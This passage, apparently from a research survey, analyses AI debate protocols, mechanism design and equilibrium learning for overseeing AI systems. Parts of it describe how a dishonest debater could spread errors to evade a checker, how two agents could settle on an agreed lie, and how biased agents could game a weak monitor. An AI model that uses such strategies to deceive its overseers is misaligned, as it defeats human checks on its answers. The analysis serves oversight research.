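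$$\max_{w\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_B w_B:\ \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{for every subclaim } i\Big\}\;=\;\min_{t\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_i t_i:\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{for every sensitive block } B\Big\}.$$

The program on the left describes how well someone can hide errors. It spreads weight over the sensitive blocks without letting too much fall on any one subclaim. The program on the right describes how well someone can search for errors. It gives each subclaim a weight $t_i$ so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Bob picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i/\sum_j t_j$.

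Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this quantity is the $\rho$ in their stability condition. Here a dishonest Alice hides the errors, whereas in prover-estimator debate a dishonest Bob hides them by spreading small mistakes over his probabilities.

| Combining rule and Alice's answers | Smallest sensitive blocks | Sensitivity | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 subclaims must be true, all answered yes | Any one subclaim | 10 | Each with probability 10% |
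| Majority of 99 papers, 50 answered yes | Any one of the 50 | 50 | Each of the 50 with probability 2% |
| Majority of 99 papers, 66 answered yes | Any 17 of the 66 | 66/17, about 3.9 | Each of the 66 with probability 1.5% |
| The data are genuine, and a majority of 99 papers, 66 answered yes | The data claim, or any 17 of the 66 | About 4.9 | The data claim with probability 20%, each of the 66 with probability 1.2% |

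As the number of papers grows, with two thirds still in favour, the sensitivity approaches 4, because overturning the majority requires reversing the findings of about a quarter of the papers in favour.

The last row shows why Bob needs unequal probabilities. If he picked uniformly from all 100 subclaims, he would catch a lie about the data only 1% of the time. The robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate* are the special case where equal probabilities are enough. One indispensable subclaim among a hundred makes a computation fragile by that paper's standard, but adds only 1 to the fractional block sensitivity.

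### The two theorems

The completeness theorem applies if Alice can split the question, and every subclaim Bob might pick, into subclaims that stay within the limit and that she can answer correctly. An honest Alice then always wins. Her answers combine correctly and pass the sensitivity check, and she has correctly answered every subclaim Bob can pick, so the judge agrees with her at the end.

The soundness theorem covers an Alice who answers the question wrongly. Whatever her strategy, Bob wins with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$:

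1. Let $B$ be the set of subclaims that Alice answers wrongly. If she has passed the checks, her answers combine to give the wrong result, while the true answers would give the right one.
2. Reversing her answers in $B$ therefore changes the result, so $B$ is a sensitive block and has a total weight of at least 1.
3. The weights of all subclaims add up to at most $\rho$, so Bob picks a subclaim in $B$ with probability at least $1/\rho$.
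4. Alice now has to defend another wrong answer, and the same argument applies at the next level. After $d$ levels, the judge faces a wrong answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, Bob exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64 in each run. The chance that he fails in all of $r$ independent runs is at most $(63/64)^r$, which falls below 1 in 1,000 at $r=439$. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full argument has almost a million final subclaims, but the judge answers only 439 questions.

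This soundness theorem holds for each question separately, unlike the one for prover-estimator debate, so Alice can't concentrate her errors on a rare kind of question and hide them in a good average.

The protocol saves little work on arguments in which every step matters. Alice can present a proof with 64 necessary steps as four groups of four groups of four steps. Each split has a sensitivity of only 4, but Bob still has just a 1/64 chance of reaching a single false step, while the judge could check all 64 steps and be certain. In the factoring example, a list of a million intervals has a sensitivity of a million, so Bob rejects it. Alice could get the list past a limit of 4 by splitting it by fours, but that would take ten levels, and Bob would catch the lie only about once or twice in a million runs. The protocol keeps such an argument out, without finding its flaw, as long as the developer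 sets low limits on both $\rho$ and $d$.

### Is honest play dominant?

Li and colleagues describe honest play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is correct for Alice when the completeness theorem's conditions hold, because no strategy can do better than always winning.

The $\delta$-dominance claim isn't correct for Bob in a single run. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong and Bob happens to know which subclaims are false. He can choose a false subclaim at every level and win every time, while a Bob who samples may win only one run in 64. Repetition narrows this gap if Bob wins overall whenever he wins at least one of $r$ runs. Sampling then lowers his chance of winning by at most $(63/64)^r$ compared with any other strategy. With 439 runs, sampling is therefore $\delta$-dominant with $\delta=0.001$, but only against an Alice whose main answer is wrong.

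Repetition also makes an honest Alice more likely to lose over a small error. Suppose her main answer is right, but one of the 66 papers she lists in support doesn't support the claim. Stability protects the conclusion, since one such error doesn't change the majority. But Bob picks that paper in one run out of 66 on average, and then exposes the error at the two lower levels at least 1/16 of the time. Over 439 runs, she has at least a 34% chance of losing at least once.

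Errors by the judge are worse. If the judge gives a random wrong answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice has only about a 1% chance of getting through 439 runs without a loss. The developer would have to count losses instead of requiring none. An honest Alice would lose 1% of runs and a lying Alice at least 2.5%. Telling these rates apart with an error probability of about 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 2,700 runs.

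### True answers without a stable argument

Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, so the right answer is yes, and that the limit is 4. If Alice lists the papers correctly, her argument has a sensitivity of 50 and she loses at once. She can do better in a single run by lying:

- She can answer yes and list 66 papers in support, of which 16 are false. Bob picks a false one with probability 16/66. If he then exposes it only 1/16 of the time, she loses one run in 66.
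- She can answer no and list 66 papers as not supporting the claim, of which 17 are false. By the same calculation, she loses about one run in 62.

Each of the two lies wins about 98% of single runs, while an honest list always loses. The right answer earns less than 0.001 more than the wrong one, so there is almost no incentive to prefer it. After 439 runs, both lies nearly always lose too, so the protocol rewards no answer to this question, including the correct one.

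Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same limitation in prover-estimator debate. They argue that a protocol that can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones should reject both, and that this "errs on the side of safety". This is reasonable for a system that discards rejected answers. But training on such questions with single runs would teach Alice to make weak evidence look strong. A developer could let her decline to answer for a payoff below that of an honest win. With single runs, that payoff would have to be above about 0.985 for declining to be better than lying. With 439 runs, almost any payoff between 0 and 1 would work.

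Some unstable arguments can be made stable. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps when individual judgments are unreliable, but not when a proof has many steps and its conclusion depends on every one. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how many realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

### Training Alice against a fixed Bob

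Since ordinary software can do Bob's whole job, a developer can train Alice alone. Bob then can't lose the ability to check and needs no extra updates to keep up with her. It also no longer matters who commits first, because Alice is learning to do well in a fixed, random environment.

The developer could still add a trained Bob who looks for flaws, for example by having the software choose subclaims in half of the runs and the trained Bob in the other half. Even a bad trained Bob would not hurt an Alice who meets the conditions of the completeness theorem, because she wins against every Bob. If he never found the flaw, the chance of exposing a lie would fall only from 1/64 to 1/128 per run. If he always found it, the chance would rise to just over one half.

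Software may not be able to check whether Alice's subclaims settle the claim. She might answer correctly about 99 papers but leave out 60 that contradict her, so her main answer could be wrong without any false subclaim for Bob to find. The soundness proof excludes this by assuming that the agreed rule rejects every invalid split. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this, and they allow the rule to reject valid splits that are hard to check. In a debate about research papers, somebody might therefore have to check at every level that the list of papers is complete, which adds to the judge's work.

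The linear program can also take a lot of computation to solve. It has a constraint for every sensitive block, and $q$ subclaims can have up to $2^q-1$ of them, which is about a million for 20 subclaims and more than $10^{29}$ for 99. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the solution immediately. For complicated rules, even finding the smallest set of answers that would change the result may be infeasible. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that this problem takes polynomial time for a perceptron, which is a weighted vote with a threshold, but is NP-complete for neural networks with several layers. Li and colleagues assume a simple combining rule and give no general running time for Bob. However, their soundness proof works for any weights that total at least 1 on each sensitive block and at most $\rho$ overall. The weights don't have to be optimal,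 so a developer could work out suitable ones once for each type of rule.

A more serious problem for training is that lies rarely lose. *LEEPS* (2026) describes a common reinforcement learning method, GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the rewards are equal, the group provides no learning signal. Suppose a group contains four honest answers and four lies, and each answer is scored by one run in which a lie has a 1/64 chance of losing. All eight answers win about 94% of the time. When one lie does lose, the other three lies get the same positive score as the honest answers. Scoring each answer by 44 runs would expose about half of the lies but require 44 judgments per answer.

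Li and colleagues cite no evidence for their claim that dominant strategies are easier to train for, but some theory supports it. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that strategies that do strictly worse than some alternative against every opponent die out under a broad class of learning rules. This holds even when the players use different rules, though the speed depends on the rule. Against the fixed Bob, a wrong answer does strictly worse than honest play wherever honest Alice has a stable argument, but the difference may be only 1/64.

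*Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021) shows that when both players learn from noisy rewards, standard algorithms can take exponentially long to eliminate bad strategies. Some strategies become bad only after the opponent stops using its own bad strategies, so they have to be eliminated in sequence. Holding Bob's strategy fixed avoids this problem, so the case for easier training depends more on being able to do that than on having a dominant strategy.

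### Why a better protocol would need more information

The low chance of exposing a lie isn't just a weakness of this protocol. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Suppose the whole tree of subclaims is visible, every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, and an honest Bob works together with the judge. To give the right verdict with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the human judgments turn out to be, they need to consult human judgment $m$ times, where

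$$m\;\ge\;(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

For $\rho=4$, $d=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this means that any method of this kind needs at least 64 judgments. The protocol uses 439, so there is some room for improvement.

The proof compares two possible sets of human judgments.

1. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so the final verdict has a sensitivity of at least $\rho^d$ to the judgments at the bottom of the tree.
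2. However Bob and the judge choose their $m$ questions, some sensitive block exists that they touch with probability at most $m/\rho^d$.
3. Reversing the judgments in that block changes the right verdict. But unless Bob or the judge asks about the block, everything they see stays the same, so they give the same verdict in both cases.

Step 1 follows a pattern known from the theory of Boolean functions. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) studies how complexity measures of Boolean functions grow when the functions are nested. It also describes a verifier who expects a particular string of bits and checks each bit with a probability given by weights like Bob's.

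The bound counts Bob's consultations together with the judge's, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge asks one question after Bob has examined the whole argument. The bound also doesn't rule out a trained Bob who can easily predict human judgments. He could search the tree himself and lead the judge to a flaw, as long as his predictions were good and the tree wasn't too large.

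The other main assumption is that human judgment is a black box. Protocols that use the internal structure of the judgments can do much better, as the single-query proof for low-degree polynomials shows. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods for using this structure would work for people, because they would essentially require the code that implements human judgment. If a trained model stands in for people, that code exists, but a proof based on it would only establish what the model would answer. The bound also requires the questions at the bottom of the tree to be different from one another, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

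## Partial and full implementation in mechanism design

In sensitivity-based debate, software can play Bob, but in most protocols trained models play both sides. Whether the rules lead to honest answers then depends on which equilibrium the models play. Economists study this kind of problem in *mechanism design*, which is about choosing rules that lead self-interested players to an outcome the designer wants, even though the players know things the designer doesn't.

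The *state*, $\theta$, is the set of facts that the players know, and $f(\theta)$ is the outcome the designer wants in that state. Rules *partially implement* $f$ if, in every state, some equilibrium leads to $f(\theta)$. They *fully implement* $f$ if, in every state, an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium leads to $f(\theta)$.

### Agreed lies

Suppose a developer asks two reviewers whether a program works. Both know the answer, and the developer pays each of them 1 if their reports match and 0 otherwise. Telling the truth is an equilibrium, because a reviewer who lies alone gets 0. But any lie that both tell is an equilibrium too, such as reporting "works" every time. These rules therefore only partially implement truthful reporting.

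If the reviewers have to read the program to know the answer, and reading lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.1, they both prefer the lie, which gives each of them 1 instead of the 0.9 they would get for the truth. Prover-verifier games have a similar coordination problem, since neither player gains by becoming informative alone.

### Maskin's theorem

The economist Eric Maskin proved that rules can fully implement $f$ in Nash equilibrium only if $f$ is *monotonic*. Suppose $f(\theta')=a$. Monotonicity requires that $f(\theta'')=a$ as well if, for every player $i$ and every outcome $b$,

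$$u_i(a;\theta')\ge u_i(b;\theta')\;\Longrightarrow\;u_i(a;\theta'')\ge u_i(b;\theta'').$$

In words, if no outcome overtakes $a$ in anyone's ranking when the state changes, the designer must still want $a$. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, summarise the proof:

1. In state $\theta'$, some equilibrium leads to $a$.
2. Any player who deviates from it alone gets an outcome they like no better than $a$.
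3. If nothing overtakes $a$ when the state becomes $\theta''$, deviating still doesn't help, so the same strategies are an equilibrium in $\theta''$.
4. Full implementation requires every equilibrium in $\theta''$ to lead to $f(\theta'')$, so $f(\theta'')=a$.

The two reviewers care only about their pay, so they rank outcomes the same way whether or not the program works. As a result, no rules that depend only on their reports can make truthful reporting the only equilibrium.

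Allowing challenges can change this. Suppose a reviewer may challenge an agreed report of "works" by naming an input, and the developer then runs the program on it. The reviewer gets 2 if the program fails and 0 if it passes. A reviewer who knows of a failure now prefers to challenge, while one who knows that the program works prefers the payment of 1 for agreeing. Agreeing to report that a broken program works is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Removing the opposite lie, that a working program is broken, would require a way to show that the program works on every input. That lie doesn't arise in a debate, because Alice wants the judge to accept her code.

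Debate depends on the judge's checks for the same reason. Alice and Bob each want to win whatever the truth is, so their preferences over verdicts don't reveal it. Only a check whose result depends on the truth can give Bob a reason to challenge Alice only when she lies. Rohin Shah's reply to Abram Demski, that no scoring rule helps if every statement has an equally convincing objection, is an instance of this argument.

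Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient for full implementation when there are at least three players. However, as Kartik, Tercieux and Holden point out, the general proofs use unappealing devices such as "integer games". In an integer game, players who disagree each name a whole number, and whoever names the largest gets the outcome they want. Since anyone could have named a larger number, disagreement is never an equilibrium. A learning algorithm placed in such a game might keep raising its number.

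### Other solution concepts

Even well-known rules that make honesty a dominant strategy can have dishonest equilibria. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is dominant. Suppose one bidder values the item at 10 and bids 0, while another values it at 8 and bids 100. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, and the first would have to pay 100 to win. Neither can gain by changing only their own bid, so this is an equilibrium in which the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

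A designer can instead rule out equilibria that rest on empty threats. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that rules with at most three stages can then implement almost any $f$ in typical economic settings, even if $f$ isn't monotonic. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to a buyer. The buyer and seller both know which, but a court can't tell. The designer wants the buyer to pay the true value.

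1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can accept 10 or challenge him.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may buy the good for 6. If he does, the seller gets both payments, 15 in total.
4. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer announces "low". Once he has paid the fine, buying at 6 earns him 8 and the coin toss only 7, so he buys. The seller expects this and challenges. The buyer ends up with −1, whereas he would have earned 0 by telling the truth. If the good is worth 10, buying earns him 4 and the coin toss 5, so he chooses the coin toss. The seller would end up with −4 by challenging, and therefore accepts 10 instead.

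This $f$ isn't monotonic, because when the good is worth more, a trade at 10 becomes more attractive to the buyer and the seller's ranking doesn't change. In Nash equilibrium, the buyer can therefore get away with lying by threatening to refuse if challenged. Subgame perfection excludes the threat because carrying it out would cost him 1. The rules work by using two outcomes that never occur in equilibrium, the sale at 6 and the coin toss, because which of them the buyer prefers depends on the state.

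*Virtual implementation* allows a small chance of an outcome other than the intended one. In a mechanism that Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima published in 1992, each player reports the state many times. The initial report matters only with a small probability, and when it does, telling the truth is the player's best choice. Each later report determines a small share of the outcome, and whoever first departs from the initial reports pays a small fine. With a thousand later reports, a lie in one of them changes only about a thousandth of the outcome, so the fine can outweigh the gain. Aghion and colleagues note that the approach can fail if players weigh probabilities in a slightly non-linear way, and that the designer must sometimes carry out an outcome that everyone knows is very inefficient.

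### Small doubts about the facts

The Moore-Repullo rules assume that the facts are common knowledge, meaning both players know the value, know that the other knows it, and so on. Aghion and colleagues instead give each player a private signal that is almost always right, and the buyer's is much more accurate than the seller's. Suppose the buyer always tells the truth in equilibrium and both players have seen a "high" signal.

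1. The buyer considers announcing "low".
2. The seller, who expects him to be truthful, would conclude that he saw a "low" signal and that hers was wrong.
3. She wouldn't challenge, so the buyer would save about 4 by lying.

Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium, however rare the errors are. Letting players randomise doesn't bring back an equilibrium close to the truth either.

With a different pattern of rare errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges, because he would take a challenge as a sign that the good was worth 10 and refuse to buy it. Aghion and colleagues prove that any sequential rules for a non-monotonic $f$ have a bad equilibrium like this under some arbitrarily small errors, so sequential rules do not reliably avoid the need for monotonicity.

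*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) responds that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, and considers only errors that fit this pattern. But in the example where truth-telling breaks down, the buyer already knows his own valuation best, so the rules described above still fail under this restriction.

Real players are sensitive to such errors too. In laboratory experiments reported in *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, signals that were wrong 5% or 10% of the time made buyers understate the value much more often and led sellers to challenge truthful announcements. Even a 1% error rate significantly increased lying.

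### Challenges that people refuse to accept

*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested similar rules without noise. The seller first chose between high effort, which cost 120 and made the good worth 260 to the buyer, and low effort, which cost 30 and made it worth 120. Both players knew the value. The buyer then announced a value, which set the price. The price was 190 if the buyer announced 260 and 175 if the buyer announced 240.

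If the seller challenged, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could buy the good for 5 more than the value he had announced. If he bought it, the seller received the price and the fine. If he refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid a fine of 250.

Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer announces 240. Once he has been fined, accepting the counter-offer of 245 would earn him 15. If he refuses, he gives up that 15 and the seller loses 745, so he will refuse if he is willing to give up just over two cents to cost the seller a dollar. The seller gets 175 by not challenging the lie, 495 if the buyer accepts after a challenge, and −250 if he refuses. Challenging therefore pays only if the buyer accepts more than 57% of the time.

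In an earlier version of the paper, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), Fehr and colleagues report that buyers refused about 80% of counter-offers. The online appendix to the 2021 paper gives further results:

- Sellers chose high effort in 260 of 460 cases, although the theory predicts that they always would.
- Buyers told small lies 54% of the time after high effort and 61% after low effort.
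- After high effort, sellers challenged only 18% of announcements of 240.
- About 82% of buyers thought that a seller would be unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240, or would never do so.

The players seem to have predicted each other well. Sellers let small lies pass because they expected buyers to retaliate, and buyers lied because they expected sellers to let it pass. Most pairs opted out of the rules when they could.

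Lowering every price by 20 gave buyers more to lose from a challenge. Small lies after high effort fell to 16%, and sellers challenged 58% of announcements of 240. But buyers still refused 80% of justified challenges after high effort. With much smaller fines, buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time.

A later redesign did achieve high rates of truth-telling. The buyer and seller announce values at the same time, and the seller pays a fine if the values differ. She has already paid this fine when she decides whether to challenge the buyer, and anger at his lie makes her more willing to do so. But the appendix proves that this design is better than the original only for partial implementation. In one example, the good is worth 260 and, if the players are vengeful enough, both announcing 240 is an equilibrium. If only the seller told the truth, she would pay the fine and the buyer would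 then refuse her challenge. Under the original rules, the same players would always tell the truth.

Zero-sum debate avoids this particular failure, because neither side can lower the other's payoff without raising its own. In the checking game, Bob gets 0 if he concedes, so he loses nothing by raising an objection that fails. Demski's larger penalty for defeated objections would make Bob cautious, much as the fines made the sellers cautious.

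### Debate protocols as mechanisms

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard for a successful protocol covers *every* equilibrium, so it is full implementation with a small allowance for errors. Whether a protocol meets this standard depends on the kind of equilibrium considered.

| Game | Kind of equilibrium | Implementation of correct verdicts or answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking game, both choose at once | Nash | Full |
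| Checking game, Bob commits first | Stackelberg | Partial |
| Prover-verifier game, both choose at once | Nash | Partial |
| Prover-verifier game, verifier commits first | Stackelberg | Full, if a perfect verifier is available |
| Doubly-efficient debate without noise | Nash | Full |
| Prover-estimator debate, Alice commits first | Approximate Stackelberg | Full, up to a small share of errors |

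For prover-estimator debate, the same argument from completeness and soundness covers Nash equilibria in which Alice plays a single model. It doesn't cover equilibria in which she randomises between models, because the theorem doesn't provide a Bob of the required size for every mixture.

### Rewards for several AI agents

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study AI agents whose preferences and abilities the designer doesn't know. One of their proposals, peer scoring, rewards an agent for how well its report predicts another agent's. It belongs to a family of methods that *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes as eliciting truthful reports without verifiable outcomes.

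In their example, the right action is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 1, both agents see a signal H. If it is 0, one of them, chosen at random, sees L and the other sees H. The rules tell both agents to take action 1 if both report H, and action 0 otherwise. The reward cancels each agent's own preference for action 1 and adds a multiple of this score:

| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
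|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees H expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. An agent that sees L expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. So honesty is an equilibrium, and it always leads to the right action.

But in another equilibrium, one agent always reports H and the other always reports L. Neither gains by switching, since the first would get −1 instead of 1/9 and the second would get 7/9 instead of 1. The reports then contain no information, so both agents always take action 0 and are wrong half the time. The agent that always reports L also earns more than the 2/3 it would average under honesty. Peer scoring therefore achieves only partial implementation here. Bergemann and colleagues leave robust full implementation to future work.

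The proposal for *coupled rewards* has a unique equilibrium. Two agents each choose a number that should equal $\theta$, but agent $i$ prefers $\theta+b_i$, where $b_i$ is its bias. In the simplest case, $b_2=-b_1$ and the designer penalises both agents for the distance between their numbers. In equilibrium they choose $\theta+\eta b_1$ and $\theta+\eta b_2$, where $\eta$ shrinks as the penalty grows. With $\eta=0.1$ and biases of 1 and −1, each number differs from $\theta$ by 0.1.

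An agreed lie isn't stable in this game, because the agents' biases point in opposite directions and at least one agent would gain by changing its number. But the designer has to know how the biases are related. If both agents have a bias of 1, they both choose $\theta+1$ and neither is penalized. Two copies of the same model could easily share a bias like this.

Bergemann and colleagues also let a weak monitor choose the rewards of a stronger agent. The agent picks a number, and the right one, $\theta$, lies between 0 and 1. The monitor sees the agent's bias but not $\theta$. It chooses from a menu of reward schedules, each designed to cancel one possible bias. If it chooses the wrong schedule, the agent sometimes picks an extreme number that the monitor strongly dislikes. The monitor therefore has a unique best choice, even if it is moderately biased itself.

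This threat makes honest mistakes more damaging. With an extreme choice at 1.8, a monitor that underestimates the agent's bias by 0.05 causes an average squared error of about 0.036, roughly 15 times the error with no extreme choices on the menu. As with the Moore-Repullo rules, the guarantee relies on players having accurate information.

### Players that learn instead of reasoning

Mechanism designers usually assume that players understand the rules and predict each other's responses. When Bergemann and colleagues refer to an AI system's "preferences", they either mean the word literally, as whatever training has reinforced, or use it as shorthand for consistent choices. A model that is still in training may not yet choose consistently, and rewards change its behaviour whether or not it understands them.

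This matters most for rules that rely on threats. Suppose two untrained models play the Moore-Repullo game with the good worth 14, and a challenged buyer accepts the offer half the time. Challenging a "low" announcement earns the seller either 15 or −2, an average of 6.5, while accepting the lie earns 10. The seller learns not to challenge unless the buyer accepts the offer more than about 71% of the time. The buyer can then learn to announce "low" every time, and without challenges it gets no practice at responding to them. The models can therefore end up in the equilibrium that subgame perfection was supposed to exclude.

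A developer has some advantages over an economist. Rewards in training cost no money, and the developer can force challenges, choose the starting models and prevent the two sides from communicating outside the protocol. If the models start close to an honest equilibrium and training keeps them there, partial implementation may be enough.

Full implementation rules out bad equilibria, but it doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that it does when they conclude that developers can train debaters with standard methods "that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games".

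## Why an equilibrium that exists may not be computed or learned

The assumption that training converges to an equilibrium covers three separate questions:

- Does the game have an equilibrium?
- Can an algorithm find one in a reasonable time?
- Do players who improve their strategies step by step arrive at one?

Nash proved only that an equilibrium exists. His proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities toward the strategies that would currently earn more. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged, and that combination is an equilibrium. The proof gives no practical way to find it. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't reliably reach an equilibrium either, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) point out in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*.

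Whether an equilibrium is hard to compute and whether learning converges to it are also separate questions. Milionis and colleagues stress that computational difficulty alone doesn't rule out convergence, because a learning rule whose steps are easy to compute may reach an equilibrium only after an astronomical number of steps.

### Computing an equilibrium

Every finite game has an equilibrium, so complexity theorists classify the problem of finding one using the class PPAD rather than the usual theory built around NP, which deals with whether a solution exists. A typical PPAD problem involves a huge network of one-way links, in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint. One must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps.

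Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Chen, Deng and Teng later proved the same for two players. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and most researchers doubt one exists. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) adds that in games with three or more players, every exact equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, even if all the payoffs are whole numbers.

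Two-player debate avoids this difficulty because it is zero-sum, and linear programming solves zero-sum games in time polynomial in the number of strategies. But language models have an enormous number of strategies. If each side writes a single message of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the payoff table has roughly $10^{301}$ rows and as many columns.

Adding debaters can make an equilibrium harder to compute, even when one side's gain is still the other's loss. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) considers two teams of two, whose members share a payoff but choose their strategies independently, and shows that finding an equilibrium to within a small error is PPAD-complete. A developer who put two separately trained models on each side of a debate could therefore face a much harder problem than with one model per side.

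A weaker kind of equilibrium may not be much easier to find. In a *correlated* equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players take turns, as they do in debate. It proves that finding a correlated equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, and that it is just as hard if the mediator may choose from only a limited number of strategy combinations.

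### Regret and average play

Players can learn without ever writing out the payoff table. Suppose Alice and Bob play $T$ rounds of a zero-sum game, using strategies $A_t$ and $B_t$ in round $t$, and $u$ is Alice's payoff. A player's *regret* is how much more they would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round, against the same sequence of opponents:

$$R_A=\max_A\sum_{t}u(A,B_t)-\sum_{t}u(A_t,B_t),\qquad R_B=\sum_{t}u(A_t,B_t)-\min_B\sum_{t}u(A_t,B).$$

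A learner is *no-regret* if its regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Let $\bar A$ be Alice's average strategy, which picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and plays what she played in that round. Let $\bar B$ be Bob's average strategy, defined the same way.

1. Add the two regrets. The payoffs that the players actually received cancel, because the game is zero-sum.
2. Divide by $T$, which gives
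$$\frac{R_A+R_B}{T}=\max_A u(A,\bar B)-\min_B u(\bar A,B).$$
3. The payoff $u(\bar A,\bar B)$ lies between the two terms on the right. So neither player could gain more than $(R_A+R_B)/T$ by switching away from the average strategies.

If both players are no-regret learners, their average play gets ever closer to equilibrium. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games*, credit this result to Freund and Schapire (1999).

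In the checking game, the formula gives Alice's lying rate. The maximum is 1, because honest Alice always earns 1. The minimum is $1-\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is her average probability of lying, because an always alert Bob would have caught every lie. So $\bar p$ equals $(R_A+R_B)/T$. If each player has a regret of 100 after 10,000 debates, Alice lied in 2% of them on average. The result holds even if Bob starts out inattentive, because every lie he misses adds to his regret, and a no-regret learner has to correct that.

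With standard methods, regret grows like $\sqrt T$, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Tsuchiya and colleagues describe a method whose regret stays below a fixed bound in zero-sum games when both players use it, so the same improvement takes only ten times as many. Unlike earlier methods that are equally fast, it doesn't need the size of the payoffs in advance, and its bound doesn't become very large in unfavourable cases. But in their setting, each player sees after every round how all of its strategies would have done against the opponent, while a language model in training gets scores only for the messages it sent.

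### Average play and the final model

A developer normally deploys the last version of a model, and the theorem guarantees little about that version. In the example above, Alice could have been honest for 9,800 rounds and then lied in all of the last 200. If Bob was alert half the time in those 200 rounds, each player's regret is exactly 100, as before. The final model always lies, even though the average strategy lies only 2% of the time.

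To deploy the average strategy, the developer would have to store every version of Alice and choose one at random for each question. Averaging the versions' weights would take less storage, but it wouldn't produce the same strategy, because a network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

Gradient methods often circle an equilibrium instead of settling at it. For example, in the checking game with costs for honest work and for checking, Alice learns to lie less while Bob checks often. Bob then learns to check less, and Alice starts lying more again. The 2022 preprint of *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, by Milionis and colleagues, cites zero-sum games in which players cycle, drift away from equilibrium or behave chaotically while their average play converges. Several methods do provably converge in many zero-sum games, including "optimistic" gradient methods, which assume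 that the next gradient will resemble the last one.

### Learning debate with oracles

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how players can keep their regret low when there are too many possible messages to list. They assume that each player has an *optimisation oracle*, a black box that finds the best message against everything the opponent has sent so far.

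1. Assign a random bonus to every possible message.
2. In each round, ask the oracle which message would have earned the most against all the opponent's past messages, counting the bonus, and send it.
3. Observe the opponent's message and add it to the record.

Without the bonuses, an opponent could predict the player's next message from the record and exploit it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that efficient learners with such a "pure" oracle can't in general avoid regret of order $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of possible messages. For 1,000-bit messages, $\sqrt N$ is about $10^{150}$. With the bonuses, the regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, and $\ln N$ is about 693. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret per round falls to 0.01 after about seven million rounds.

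In these figures, a strategy is a single message, but in a debate, Bob's strategy has to specify a reply to every message Alice might send. If both write 1,000 bits, $\ln N$ is about $693\times 2^{1000}$, and the bound is useless. Limiting Bob to networks with a billion 16-bit weights brings $\ln N$ down to about 11 billion, but reaching an average regret of 0.01 would still take on the order of 110 trillion rounds.

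The oracle also performs most of the computation. Chen and colleagues count each call as one unit of time, although the oracle has to find the best of $2^{1000}$ messages. In the factoring example, Bob's oracle would have to factor the number. The theorem doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it assumes that each player can already find a best reply. A language model can at best approximate such an oracle, by sampling some messages and favouring those that score well.

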